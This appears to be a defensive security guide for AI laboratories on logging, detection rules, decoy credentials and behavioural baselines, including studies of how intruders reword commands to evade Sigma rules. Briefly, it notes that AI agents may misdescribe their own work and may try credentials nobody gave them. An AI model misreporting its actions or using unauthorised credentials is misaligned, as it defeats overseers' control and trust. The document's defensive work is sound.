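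Windows records some tampering with its logging. It logs event 1102 when someone clears the audit log and event 4719 when someone changes what the machine records. CISA also recommends watching for attempts to read the logging configuration. By default, any user can read the rules of Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, and learn which actions it ignores.

An empty search result can also hide a gap in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that security teams may take a failed query to mean that nothing happened. One safeguard is to create a harmless test event that each important query should always find. Security teams should also measure how long logs take to arrive. The intruder at a law firm began copying files four minutes after entry, so logs delivered every 15 minutes could have arrived after the copying began.

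### From an action back to a person

Suppose the storage log shows that an account called `training-service` read a weight file at 14:10. To decide whether this was normal, an analyst has to find out who or what was using the account.

Shared credentials make it hardest to tell who did what. If ten engineers know the same administrator password, the log shows only that one of them, or someone who stole it, used the account. A shared credential was involved in the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The best remedy is to give each engineer a separate account. Where a system supports only one administrator account, engineers can get access through a service that records who asked, when and why, and changes the password after each use.

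Even with separate accounts, the logs need to link each session to the account that originally logged in. When an engineer on Linux switches to the `root` account, which has full control of the machine, ordinary process records show the user as `root`. Linux's audit system can also keep the identity of the original account, along with a session number, and pass both to every program started from that session. This link usually breaks when the engineer submits a job, because the scheduler's own software starts the job later on another machine, so the scheduler's records are needed to trace the job back to the engineer.

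Service accounts need different treatment. CISA recommends defining when each automated tool should run, which machines it should connect, and which accounts it may affect. Comparing activity with these definitions may reveal a service account in the wrong place, but if 500 jobs share the account, the comparison doesn't identify which job made a particular read. The laboratory can fix this by issuing each job a temporary credential containing the job's number, which the storage log then records along with the account.

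If an AI agent uses the SSH key and cloud login of the researcher who started it, its commands look the same as the researcher's in most logs. A CISA (2026) notice about joint guidance from six agencies lists accountability gaps and privilege escalation among the risks of agents. Giving every agent the same `agent` account would distinguish agents from people, but it would create another shared credential.

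A per-run identity solves both problems. Each time someone starts an agent, the system creates an identity for that run alone, with only the permissions the task needs and an expiry time. For a researcher called Alice, the records could connect as follows:

1. Alice signs in from her laptop at 13:30, and the sign-in service gives the session the number S1.
2. She asks an agent to test a new model. The program that launches agents creates run 8412 and records S1, Alice's name and the task.
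3. A credential service issues a temporary credential for run 8412, valid for two hours.
4. The agent submits job J77, and the scheduler records that run 8412 submitted it.
5. Job J77 reads the weight file at 14:10 with a credential that carries both numbers.

An analyst can follow these links back from the file to J77, run 8412, session S1 and Alice's laptop. If the agent starts other agents, the record of each new run should also identify its parent run. If a whole team shares an agent through a chat channel, the launcher should create a new run for each request and record who made the request.

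The launcher, scheduler and credential service must write these links themselves, because an agent that could choose its own run number might give another agent's number. The credential service becomes an attractive target, and jobs may stop when it fails, so it needs strong protection and a backup.

Unlike people, AI agents can leave a transcript of their instructions, tool calls and results. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to continuously monitor agents' behaviour, decisions and use of tools. A transcript may show why an agent opened a file, but it is weaker evidence of what happened on the machine, because a script can do things that never appear in its output and an agent may describe its own work incorrectly. Analysts should check the transcript against process, network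 and storage records.

Even a complete chain ends at a login session and doesn't prove who was using it. If an intruder stole Alice's session, the records will correctly lead to S1 but make Alice look responsible. The device and source address may help, but asking her is often the quickest check. The Australian Signals Directorate says that security teams investigating stolen credentials or insiders need the authority to question users about their activity.

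### How much to store, and for how long

A rough estimate of log volume helps a laboratory decide how much it can record. The figures below are assumptions for a cluster of 10,000 machines, with 1 kB equal to 1,000 bytes. Real volumes will depend heavily on how much the cluster's users and agents do.

| Records | Assumed volume | Data per day | Suggested retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process launches | 1 per second per machine, 1 kB each | 864 GB | 1 year |
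| Network flows | 2 per second per machine, 0.2 kB each | 346 GB | 1 year |
| Control-plane calls | 500 per second in total, 2 kB each | 86 GB | 3 years |
| Sign-ins, SSH sessions, script contents and job submissions | 5 MB per machine per day | 50 GB | 3 years |
| Reads from weight storage | 200 per second in total, 1 kB each | 17 GB | 3 years |

The total is about 1.36 TB a day, or 498 TB a year. Logs are repetitive, so they compress well. If compression reduces them to a fifth of their size, the retention periods in the table require about 122 TB per copy. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, each copy costs about $2,400 a month, which is very little for an organisation that can afford 10,000 machines.

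Searching the data costs much more. At an assumed SIEM price of $2 per gigabyte, sending everything would cost about $1 million a year. The laboratory could instead send all the records in the last three rows and the most useful tenth of the process launches and network flows, which would total 275 GB a day and cost about $200,000 a year. The other records would remain in the cheaper store for investigations.

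Staff numbers are a poor guide to log volumes. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that an organisation with 400 to 2,000 employees plan for a SIEM that can take 250 to 600 GB, presumably per day. The example cluster produces more than twice the upper figure before filtering, and if agents raised process launches to ten per second on every machine, the daily total would exceed 9 TB. A laboratory should measure log volumes on a sample of its machines for a week before it signs a contract.

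Logging also uses computing power. When many machines train one model together, a slow machine can delay the others, so engineers may ask to exempt the training machines from logging. Before agreeing, the security team should measure the slowdown and try recording fewer types of event. Exempting the machines that load the weights would leave a gap in the logs for machines that intruders want to reach.

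Official retention periods for logs vary. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests keeping at least a year of administrative and security events and 90 days of background information. Vought requires agencies to keep six months of logs immediately searchable and a year retrievable, although six months of searchable logs is required only at the highest level of his maturity scale. He dropped some of the 2021 requirements because keeping huge quantities of logs without a clear use had proved impractical or too expensive for most agencies.

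Ninety days is too short for most of a laboratory's records. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days to detect espionage, so at least half of those intrusions lasted longer than 90 days, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that discovery can take up to 18 months. Keeping records of process launches and network flows for a year would cover many of these cases. The records with a three-year retention period are worth keeping longer because they show who had access to the weights and whether anyone read them, and they make up only about a ninth of the daily volume.

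If the budget can't cover all of this, the laboratory should first keep records of network flows between machines working on the same training job for less time. It should keep records of flows that leave the cluster, since investigators will need them to work out where a stolen file went. Next, it could replace identical process records from a large job with one record and a count, as long as it keeps any command that ran on only some of the machines. The records that link agent runs and jobs to people should last as long as the records of what those runs and jobs did, or investigators won't be able to trace old actions to anyone.

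## Rules for known misuse, forbidden routes and decoy credentials

Fixed rules are the quickest way to start searching a laboratory's records once they reach its SIEM. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) describes rules as the main method companies use to detect attackers inside their networks. Rules are simple to run, and each alert names and describes the suspected attack, so the analyst knows where to begin. But someone has to foresee each kind of misuse and write a rule for it.

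### From file hashes to outcomes

Attackers can avoid some rules much more easily than others. The security researcher David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranks the signs of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change, with the attacker's methods above details that are easy to change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research group at the U.S. non-profit MITRE, built on this idea to score individual rules.

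Rules that match a file's hash are the weakest, since any edit to the file defeats them. They are even less useful against living off the land, because the intruder runs the administrator's own copy of `ssh`, so the hash is the same as in legitimate use.

Rules that match command text can distinguish suspicious uses of a tool from ordinary ones, but an intruder can evade them by rewording the command.

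A parent-child process rule matches one program starting another, regardless of how the user words the command. CISA's examples are Word starting PowerShell and, on Linux, a text editor starting `curl` or SSH. In a laboratory, these rules work best for programs with a narrow job, such as one that only converts datasets and has no reason to open a shell. They work less well for a researcher's notebook or a coding agent, which may open a shell every few minutes.

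Sequence rules match combinations of events that are harmless separately. For instance, an account might list a cluster's secrets, read one, and log in to an unfamiliar machine ten minutes later. Few harmless tasks produce all three steps, but the rule fails if one record is missing or the intruder takes longer than the rule's time window.

The strongest rules match an outcome that the intruder needs, such as reading a secret, whichever program or command produced it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of scheduled tasks, which make Windows run a program at a set time. A rule can match the text of the `schtasks` command, but people can also create tasks without that command. Windows event 4698 records the creation of the task itself, so a rule that matches this event is harder to avoid. The highest of the Center's five levels covers behaviours that its researchers consider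 unavoidable for anyone using a given technique.

A rule that is hard to evade can still raise many false alarms, because administrators also schedule tasks and read secrets. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* therefore adds a method for judging ambiguous actions by their context and by what happens alongside them.

### A rule in the Sigma format

Sigma is an open format for writing detection rules as short text files. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains it, designed the format to work with any type of log, and conversion software translates each rule into the search language of a particular SIEM. The rule below detects copying of the Windows account database, the file that Volt Typhoon stole from its victims. It comes from *Ntdsutil Abuse* (Bencherchali, 2022), with some descriptive lines removed and comments added after the `#` signs.

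```yaml
title: Ntdsutil Abuse              # name shown on the alert
status: test                       # usable, but may need adjusting
tags:
    - attack.t1003.003             # the technique, in MITRE's catalogue
logsource:
    product: windows               # search Windows records
    service: application           # only the application log
detection:
    selection:
        Provider_Name: 'ESENT'     # the database engine wrote the record
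        EventID:                   # the event has one of these numbers
            - 216
            - 325
            - 326
            - 327
        Data|contains: 'ntds.dit'  # its text names the account database
    condition: selection           # alert if all of this is true
falsepositives:                    # known harmless causes
    - Legitimate backup operation/creating shadow copies
level: medium                      # suggested priority
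```

The tag refers to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. ESENT is the database engine built into Windows, and the four events record that it created, opened, closed or moved a database. Within `selection`, a record must match every field, but its event number can be any of the four. The `falsepositives` line is a note for analysts and doesn't suppress alerts, so a backup that makes the engine log one of these events will raise an alert until someone writes an exception for it.

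This rule examines one record at a time. In August 2024, version 2.0 of the format added correlation rules, which can examine several. According to Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0*, these rules can count events or distinct values within a period, or match events that happen close together or in a set order. A team could count distinct values to detect an account that reads 30 different secrets in five minutes.

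### Why matching command text is fragile

CISA's example of the shortened `ntdsutil` command shows that a text rule can miss an ordinary spelling of a command. Bencherchali's rule, *Suspicious Usage Of Active Directory Diagnostic Tool (ntdsutil.exe)* (2022), allows for this by matching fragments that appear in both the short and full forms. It also checks the original name stored inside the program, so it still works if someone has renamed the file.

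Matching fragments catches more variants but also more harmless commands. *Invocation of Active Directory Diagnostic Tool (ntdsutil.exe)* (Patzke, 2019) provides a rule that fires whenever `ntdsutil` starts, regardless of how the command is worded. This is reasonable for a program that most networks rarely use, but not for Python.

Both rules depend on the intruder using `ntdsutil`. The database-engine rule doesn't, but it would still miss a copy taken from a backup stored on another machine. CISA therefore suggests combining several records of the same theft: the command, the new files, access to the database, the use of special privileges, and the login that shows who was responsible. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has begun to identify the distinct ways of carrying out each technique, so that defenders can check how many their rules cover.

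### How many published rules an intruder could avoid

Uetz and colleagues tested how common this weakness is. They took all 292 Sigma rules for Windows program launches in the public collection as of February 2021. For each rule, they tried to perform the malicious action in a way that triggered it, and then to achieve the same effect without triggering that rule or any other in the set.

Uetz and colleagues could fully avoid 110 of the rules and partly avoid another 19, or 44% in total. They thought they might be able to avoid another 51 but could not confirm it. They also found 12 broken rules that did not detect what they were meant to. The successful changes affected only how the command was written, such as its spelling or the order of its parts. They consider this a basic limit of fixed rules, because no rule writer can list every variation.

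A program called AMIDES runs alongside the ordinary rules to catch commands that evade them. It learns from the text of the rules and from harmless commands on the organisation's own network. When a new command resembles the rules more than it resembles the harmless commands, AMIDES raises an alert and lists the rules the command may have been written to avoid.

The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of records from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. They tested it on the next two weeks of records, along with 512 commands they had written to avoid the rules. AMIDES detected 358 of these commands, or 70%, with no false alarms among more than 74 million harmless events. For 95% of the commands it detected, the rule that the command was written to avoid was among its first ten suggestions. A more sensitive setting raised detection to 75%, but then only about one alert in ten was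 correct.

AMIDES would probably raise false alarms in an AI laboratory, although it raised none on the harmless records in the test. Those records came from machines that ran a remote-controlled web browser and a few related programs, such as PDF viewers, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. In an AI laboratory, researchers and AI agents start new programs and write new commands all day. AMIDES also can't recognise an attack that resembles none of the rules.

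*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) proposes another remedy, in which a language model helps write extra rules for techniques an attacker could switch to on a particular network. Uetz and colleagues had warned that automatically generated rule variants may raise too many false alarms unless someone adjusts them to local conditions. Taking account of the network should help, since a company can leave out rules for systems it doesn't have.

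### Exceptions accumulate

Defenders also weaken rules themselves. If a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainer usually adds an exception. One Sigma rule, for example, raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks. Microsoft's Defender antivirus deleted and recreated its own tasks at every upgrade, so a maintainer changed the rule to ignore machine accounts.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed such exceptions through nine years of changes to the Sigma collection. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. They suggest exceptions persist because maintainers review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

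Many of the exceptions depend on something an intruder can choose. Of those based on file paths, 64% would apply to a program without special privileges if the user gave it a suitable name or location. About a third require permission to write to a protected system folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with the 12% that are both broad and open to unprivileged programs, and leaving alone the 18% that name one specific file in a protected place.

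These figures come from a public collection, and one of the researchers checked the classification by hand, but nobody else confirmed the labels. Companies' private exceptions could be better or worse. A laboratory can limit the damage by giving each exception an owner and an expiry date, and by making it as specific as possible. "Ignore the backup service account when it runs on these two servers" is much safer than "ignore any program called `backup`".

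### What rules detect well on clusters and cloud accounts

Rules are often more reliable on the control plane than on individual machines. A person can write the same command in many ways, but a request to read a Kubernetes secret has to reach the cluster's control plane, which can record the requested action and its target in a standard form.

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, published a list of its rules for clusters and Amazon cloud accounts. The table groups some of them by what they detect. The last column gives examples of likely causes that a laboratory would have to allow for.

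| What the rules match | Why an intruder might cause it | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An identity asks the cloud provider which account it belongs to for the first time | Someone has found a key and wants to know what it opens | An engineer sets up a new job |
| A long-lived access key appears from a new address | Someone has copied the key to another machine | An employee is travelling |
| One account lists secrets across the cluster or reads many of them quickly | Someone is looking for more credentials | A deployment tool updates its settings |
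| Someone creates a container with high privileges or access to the host machine's files | The intruder wants to control the machine under the container | An administrator installs a driver or monitoring program |
| A program requests a new token for a service account | The intruder wants to act as another service | A storage component renews its access |

Most of these events have few legitimate causes, so a team can identify those causes and write narrow exceptions for them. For example, the laboratory might permit privileged containers only when the official deployment system creates them from an approved image, and treat all others as suspicious.

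If the laboratory gives every AI agent run its own identity, a rule about first use will fire every time an agent starts, because each identity is new. The rule should instead compare something that lasts longer than one run, such as the person who started the agent, the kind of task, or the agent's usual permissions. Rules about first use also need a record of earlier activity, which makes them similar to behavioural baselines.

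Elastic advises customers not to exempt everything an approved agent starts from alerts. A team can silence alerts about repeated package installations on a build machine, but it should still receive alerts when the agent collects credentials or connects to an unusual destination. Elastic also prefers rules that detect such outcomes to rules that detect sequences of events, because it considers sequence rules easier to evade.

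Elastic's list is a useful starting point, though it is also marketing. The company matched its rules to public accounts of the intrusion and demonstrated a related product on mock data. It doesn't claim that the rules cover everything the agents tried, and the exercise can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise on a busy research cluster.

### Forbidden routes

A policy rule is useful even when nobody knows what the intruder will do. The laboratory decides which routes administrators may use and raises an alarm when anyone uses another. CISA recommends choosing a small set of administration tools, logging their use in detail, and either blocking all other administration tools or raising an alert when someone uses them.

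Suppose a laboratory has 20 workstations that administrators use only for sensitive work. They connect from these to an SSH gateway, and only the gateway can connect to the servers that manage the weight store. An engineer who needs access opens a ticket describing the task. After a colleague approves it, an access service gives the engineer administrator rights on the named server for two hours.

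The security team can now write simple rules. It should receive an alarm if:

- someone connects to a management server from anywhere except the gateway
- someone connects to the gateway from a machine that isn't one of the 20 workstations
- an account uses administrator rights when it has no valid ticket
- an engineer with a valid ticket tries to enter a server that the ticket doesn't cover.

These rules don't depend on which commands the intruder types. Someone who steals an engineer's password will probably use it from the wrong machine or without a ticket, and working during office hours, as Volt Typhoon may have done, won't hide either mistake. Even a refused connection should raise an alarm, because it may mean the password is no longer secret.

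CISA recommends each part of this arrangement: dedicated workstations, a gateway (which it calls a bastion host) and time-limited access. It also gives other examples of simple boundaries. An account that administers a whole Windows network should log in only to domain controllers. An employee's workstation shouldn't connect directly to a database behind a website, because only the web server needs to. A company that uses one remote-support product and keeps a second as a backup can treat any third product as suspicious.

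These rules work only if staff follow the official route. A laboratory should first run them against a month of old records, which will probably reveal forgotten scripts and engineers who bypass the gateway because it is slow. The security team can then fix the gateway or add a second approved route. If it adds an exception for every shortcut, an intruder can use the same shortcuts without triggering the rules.

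Attackers also have reason to target the approved route. An intruder who controls an engineer's workstation during a valid session will pass all four checks, and so will a malicious administrator with a genuine ticket. The access service needs strong protection because whoever controls it can grant rights to anyone. Laboratories also need an emergency account for when that service fails. Its use should alert several people immediately, and one of them should confirm the emergency by phone.

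Time-limited access suits AI agents because each run already has a defined task. A researcher or an automatic policy can approve the usual permissions when the run starts, while a person approves any request for more. The agent must not be able to approve its own access requests. Otherwise every action would have an approval on record, but there would be no evidence that anyone had considered it.

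### Program allowlists and their cost

An allowlist is a list of programs that may run on a machine, and the operating system blocks everything else. CISA points to AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control on Windows, and to Gatekeeper on macOS. Rules for these lists can identify a program by its publisher, version, name or location. An allowlist would have stopped the criminal at the law firm from starting WinSCP, unless the firm had approved it.

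An allowlist alone does little against the misuse of tools that are already installed. `ssh` and PowerShell will be on the list because administrators need them. CISA therefore recommends different lists for different roles. For example, an accountant's machine might not be allowed to run PowerShell. But a list for AI researchers has to include Python, which also allows any program they write in Python.

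The time spent on approvals depends heavily on how often people need new programs. Researchers install packages and compile their own code, and each new version of a compiled program has a different hash. If 500 researchers each needed approval for three programs a week, and each review took five minutes, the reviews would occupy about three full-time employees. Researchers would probably lose even more time to delays, because they might wait hours to run a test that takes one minute. Some people would look for ways around the system, and reviewers who face 1,500 requests a week might start approving them without checking.

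A laboratory can reduce this burden by applying strict lists only where work changes slowly. Administrators' workstations, gateways and the servers that manage the weights need few programs, so an unexpected one there deserves immediate attention. On the research cluster, the laboratory could automatically approve containers that come from its own build system. Such approval confirms where a container came from, but not what a researcher or agent does inside it.

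Elsewhere, the security team can set the list to record unapproved programs without blocking them. The team can then write alerts for the few programs that matter most, such as remote-support software, and keep the other records for investigations. This lets researchers keep working, but it also lets an intruder run an unapproved program until someone responds.

### Decoy credentials and decoy weight files

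A decoy credential is a key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The laboratory leaves it where an intruder is likely to look and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Unlike the others in this section, this rule requires no knowledge of normal work or of the intruder's tools.

Suitable places for a decoy cloud key include a cloud settings file on an administrator's workstation, a Kubernetes secret with a believable name, the environment variables of a build job, and an old page in the internal wiki. The key should belong to a real identity with no permissions. When someone uses it, the cloud provider refuses the request but records the attempt and the source address. If each location contains a different key, defenders can also tell where the intruder found it.

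False alarms are rare because ordinary work never requires the decoy key. But some security scanners test every credential they find, and a curious engineer may do the same. An AI agent that can't complete its task may also search for credentials and try one. The laboratory should want to know about this even if no outsider controls the agent, because the agent has used a credential that nobody gave it.

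An alarm on reading a decoy credential arrives earlier than an alarm on using it, but is much less reliable because backup programs and search indexes read whole folders without using anything in them. For most decoy credentials, it is better to send an immediate alarm when someone uses the credential and to record who read it for the investigation.

A decoy weight file works differently, because reading it is the suspicious act. The laboratory can place one beside real models, with a plausible name and size but random numbers inside. At the storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, a one-terabyte decoy would cost about $20 a month. An intruder who copies the whole folder may reach the decoy before the real weights, but this depends on luck. Jobs that back up the folder or check it for damaged files will also read the decoy, so the alarm needs exceptions for those jobs.

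The main weakness of decoys is that an intruder may never touch them. An intruder who has watched an administrator for weeks may already have a working credential and know the name of the real weight file. An employee may know which files colleagues use, and an intruder who reads the security team's notes may find a list of the decoys. An experienced attacker can also recognise some widely used decoy products. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that no intruder is present.

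Decoys also become less convincing as the laboratory changes. A key for a cloud account that closed last year, or a model name that no longer fits the others, looks suspicious to anyone who knows the laboratory. The security team should replace decoys when the real systems change, and test each one from time to time by using it and checking that the alarm still arrives. It should keep the list of decoy locations from the cluster's administrators and send the alarms through a system they don't control. It also has to make sure nobody accidentally gives a decoy identity real permissions, for instance by adding it to a group that includes every account, because an intruder could then use the decoy to get further into the network.

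## Baselines of normal administrator behaviour

An intruder who takes over an engineer's valid session breaks none of the policy rules described so far, but may do things the engineer never does. A behavioural baseline can show how unusual those actions are.

### Building a baseline

The team first chooses the entity whose behaviour it will model, then the features (the properties it will count) and the time window (how much history it will use). The table lists suggested starting points, which a laboratory should test on its own records.

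| Entity | Features to count | Time window | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Hosts they log in to, devices they log in from, types of administrative request | 30 to 90 days | Someone is on call for another team |
| Machine | Programs that start on it, machines that connect to it | 30 days, starting again when its role changes | A software update |
| Service account | Machines it works from, control-plane calls, storage folders it reads | 90 days | Engineers deploy a new service |
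| Agent run | Credentials, destinations and storage folders | The last few hundred runs of the same kind of task | A researcher invents a new kind of task |

A baseline built from a long window of activity includes tasks that people do only once a quarter, but it also includes work they did for teams they left months ago, so that work would still look normal for them.

The next step is to score each new event by its rarity. A simple formula is:

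score = −log₂ p, where p = (n + 1) / (N + K)

N is the number of past events, n is how many of them had the same value as the new event, and K is the number of possible values. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the event was half as likely. Without the added 1, a host that someone had never visited would have a probability of zero and an infinite score.

Suppose an engineer has opened 4,000 sessions on a network of 200 hosts. If she logs in to a host she has never used, p is 1/4,200 and the score is 12.0 bits. If she logs in to a host she has used 1,500 times, p is 1,501/4,200 and the score is 1.5 bits.

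The score also depends on how much history an account has. A new employee with no past sessions scores 7.6 bits on every host. A service account with 40,000 past logins scores 15.3 bits on a new host, even if its job is to set up new hosts. With one threshold for all accounts, analysts would receive too many alerts about the busiest ones.

It is better to set the alert threshold according to how many alerts analysts have time to investigate. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a login detector, tested at Dropbox, that partly works this way. If the security team sets a budget of five alerts a day, the detector raises an alert about an ambiguous login only if it ranks among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

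Some research detectors raise an alert when an event scores higher than anything in a harmless test period. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that the number of false alarms depends on how much data the test period contained. If harmless behaviour stays the same, a threshold based on 10,000 events will produce about 100 false alarms in the next million. When they set one detector's threshold using only part of its test period, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector itself had not changed.

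A team can add the scores of several features only if the features are independent. Suppose three of the engineer's 4,000 sessions began between 3 and 4 a.m. With 24 possible hours, another session at that time scores 10.0 bits, and a visit to a new host in the same session brings the total to 22.0. But engineers who work at 3 a.m. are often repairing something unfamiliar, so the two events tend to occur together and the total exaggerates how strange the session is. The team could count combinations of host and hour instead, or keep a separate baseline for on-call shifts.

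### Peer groups

The engineer's colleagues provide a second comparison. If 600 of their 60,000 sessions were to the host that is new to her, p is 601/60,200 and the score falls from 12.0 bits to about 6.6. She may have taken over a colleague's task. If none of them had used the host, the peer score would be 15.9 bits, and the login would deserve a closer look.

Always using the lower of the two scores would be risky, because an intruder with her account could then visit any host that her colleagues use. Averaging the two probabilities gives 7.6 bits in this example. The team can also show analysts both scores so they can see why a login stands out.

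A detector by Siadati and Memon groups people and machines by attributes such as a person's team and a machine's location. If engineers often log in from machines in New York to machines in San Francisco, the detector can accept such a login from an engineer who has never made one.

Peer groups work best when colleagues use the same few machines. At Dropbox, more than 90% of machines exchanged logins with at most ten others in each direction. In a laboratory, a group called "researchers" would probably be too broad, because its members together use almost every machine. The only administrator of a weight store has no real peers, so policy rules are more useful for that person.

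### Drift and contaminated history

Normal behaviour changes as people join projects and engineers replace software. This is called drift, and a baseline that ignores it produces more and more false alarms. One remedy is a rolling window, such as Hopper's 30-day window. Another is to reduce the weight of old events gradually. If the weight halves every 30 days, an engineer's 1,500 visits to a host count as about 188 after 90 days with no new visits.

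An intruder's activity can become part of an adaptive baseline. Security teams usually build the first baseline from whatever records they have, which may already include an intruder's activity. Volt Typhoon had access to some networks for at least five years, longer than any window in the table. If an intruder had already used the engineer's account to visit the new host 40 times, the next visit would score 6.7 bits instead of 12.0.

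This problem may not show up in research results. Moon and colleagues found that the released code of one detector, MAGIC, removes activity connected to the known attack from its training data. A company that doesn't suspect an intrusion wouldn't know what to remove.

There are several ways to limit the damage:

- Before relying on a new baseline, the team can compare it with tickets and inventories, and ask system owners to explain routes that appear in neither. Hopper's designers, for instance, had Dropbox's security team approve the list of automated logins that the software would ignore.
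- The team can keep an old copy of the baseline and compare it with the current one every few months. An intruder who introduces new habits slowly may never score highly on any one day, but the total change may be obvious.
- Sessions under investigation should stay out of the counts until an analyst has cleared them. After a confirmed intrusion, the team should delete the intruder's sessions and score the old records again.

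Peer groups help too, because an intruder on one account can distort that person's history much more than the history of 15 colleagues.

### Classifiers for command lines

The list of hosts is short, so software can count visits to each one. Commands are harder to count because many contain a new file name, address or number. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to separate malicious commands from harmless ones. Precision is the share of a classifier's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious commands that it catches. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

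Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) provide an early example in *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*. They used records from Microsoft's EDR product and 1,987 labelled commands for five Windows programs. Their software split each command, and the command of the program that started it, into short pieces of text and represented each piece by numbers that reflect the contexts in which it appears. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96.

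Ongun and colleagues also tried to reduce the labelling work. Their software repeatedly selected commands for labelling, choosing those with the least certain classifications and those that were most unusual. With only 160 labelled commands, precision and recall reached 97% or more for four of the five programs.

The test was easier than real use in some ways. About three quarters of the labelled commands were malicious, whereas almost all commands on a working network are harmless. Two of the terms the classifier rated most suspicious, `aptsimulator` and `attackiq`, indicated authorised attack exercises, so it had partly learned to recognise tests. In a trial with a security analyst, the classifier correctly labelled 58% of the first 50 new commands and 73% of the third 50, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. Even experts sometimes couldn't tell from the command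 alone whether a use of the programming tool `msbuild` was malicious.

The gap between test and practice was much larger in Stamp's *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022). Stamp trained a separate classifier for each of 16 Windows programs, and those he could test had an average F1 score of 0.99. On a virtual machine, they detected all 83 malicious commands he ran, while Microsoft's Defender antivirus detected 8, although some of the 83 came from the training data. He then ran the classifiers on live commands from many computers and got far more false alarms than he expected, because malicious commands are so rare. He concluded that such a classifier shouldn't raise alerts directly without another filter.

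Later researchers turned to language models. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (2024) reports that a model trained first on a large collection of commands was better at recognising rare kinds of command. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 50 malicious Volt Typhoon commands from Microsoft and CISA reports, matched with 50 harmless commands that used the same programs. BERT, a widely used language model, classified more than 99% of their ordinary validation data correctly but caught only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands.

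The high first figure means little because the ordinary data contained about 15 harmless commands for every malicious one. A program that labelled every command harmless would have been right 94% of the time.

SENTINEL adds three parts to BERT. The first examines individual characters, the second considers up to five commands within an hour, and the third looks for commands unlike the training data. It caught 94% of the Volt Typhoon commands but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. On the ordinary data, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 harmless commands, it caught 82% of malicious commands, compared with 70% for BERT. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that the Volt Typhoon test was small and that 24% of its malicious commands resembled training examples. They tested only Windows commands, and the one-hour limit means SENTINEL cannot link an intruder's commands to those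 from a visit a week earlier.

Google has probably the most useful evidence, because it ran its detectors on its own network. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system. Loose rules first select any command that could be malicious, and a small classifier then rejects most of the false alarms. A language model wrote the classifier's training data, with 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands for each type of attack, which took about 20 minutes. In a test on past investigations of reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command prompt), this classifier had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on examples that an expert had collected over several days.

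A classifier that counted short sequences of words did as well as more complex classifiers based on language models. Many malicious commands contain a short, distinctive fragment, which the complex models sometimes missed in long commands. This is encouraging for a laboratory with a small security team, because simple classifiers take little compute to run on every event.

Google's detector for living-off-the-land attacks received about 6 billion events a day. Its rules passed on about 2,000 of them, and its classifier passed on fewer than one a day. After software removed duplicates, analysts received 0.15 tickets a day, or about one a week. Momeni and colleagues don't report how many of these tickets were real attacks, and the figures can't show how many attacks the system missed.

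One test measured the effect of drift on the reverse-shell detector by comparing two versions. One version never changed, while the other was retrained every day on analysts' verdicts, whose weight faded to zero over 180 days. On a year of commands, the fixed version found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms. The updated version found the same 43 and ten more, with 30 false alarms. For a laboratory whose tools change quickly, this is a strong argument for recording every verdict in a form that software can learn from.

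General-purpose language models can also judge commands without special training. *HIDBench* (2026) tested several on recorded attacks from exercises by DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency. Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 69%, 86% and 100% on three datasets. The benchmark's other figures imply that its recall on the same datasets was about 50%, 10% and nearly 100%. These uneven results make it hard to predict how well a model would work on a new network. Momeni and colleagues also consider large language models too expensive to run on every event, so the models may be more useful for sorting alerts.

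### Following logins from machine to machine

Whether a login is suspicious may depend on the logins before it. Ho and colleagues studied 15 months of successful logins at Dropbox, more than 780 million. After they removed printing, routine automation and similar records, 3.5 million remained. Alerting on every login with a new combination of account and machines would still have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month. Most of these logins were harmless, such as those from people who were on call or had just returned from a long holiday.

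The detector Hopper looks for two things an intruder usually has to do during lateral movement: switch to someone else's credentials, and reach a machine that the first victim couldn't. Suppose Alice's laptop connects to server Y under her name, and Y then connects to server Z under Bob's. Hopper joins the two logins into a path if they happened within 24 hours of each other, which was Dropbox's limit for a session. If Bob hasn't used Y recently, someone who started from Alice's laptop must have switched to his account. Hopper then raises an alert if Alice hasn't used Z in the past 30 days.

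If Bob has also logged in to Y that day, he may have made the second connection himself. Hopper uses rarity only in these ambiguous cases. It checks how often each connection occurred in the past month and how often anyone went from the first machine to the last, then raises an alert if the path is rare enough to fit within the daily alert budget.

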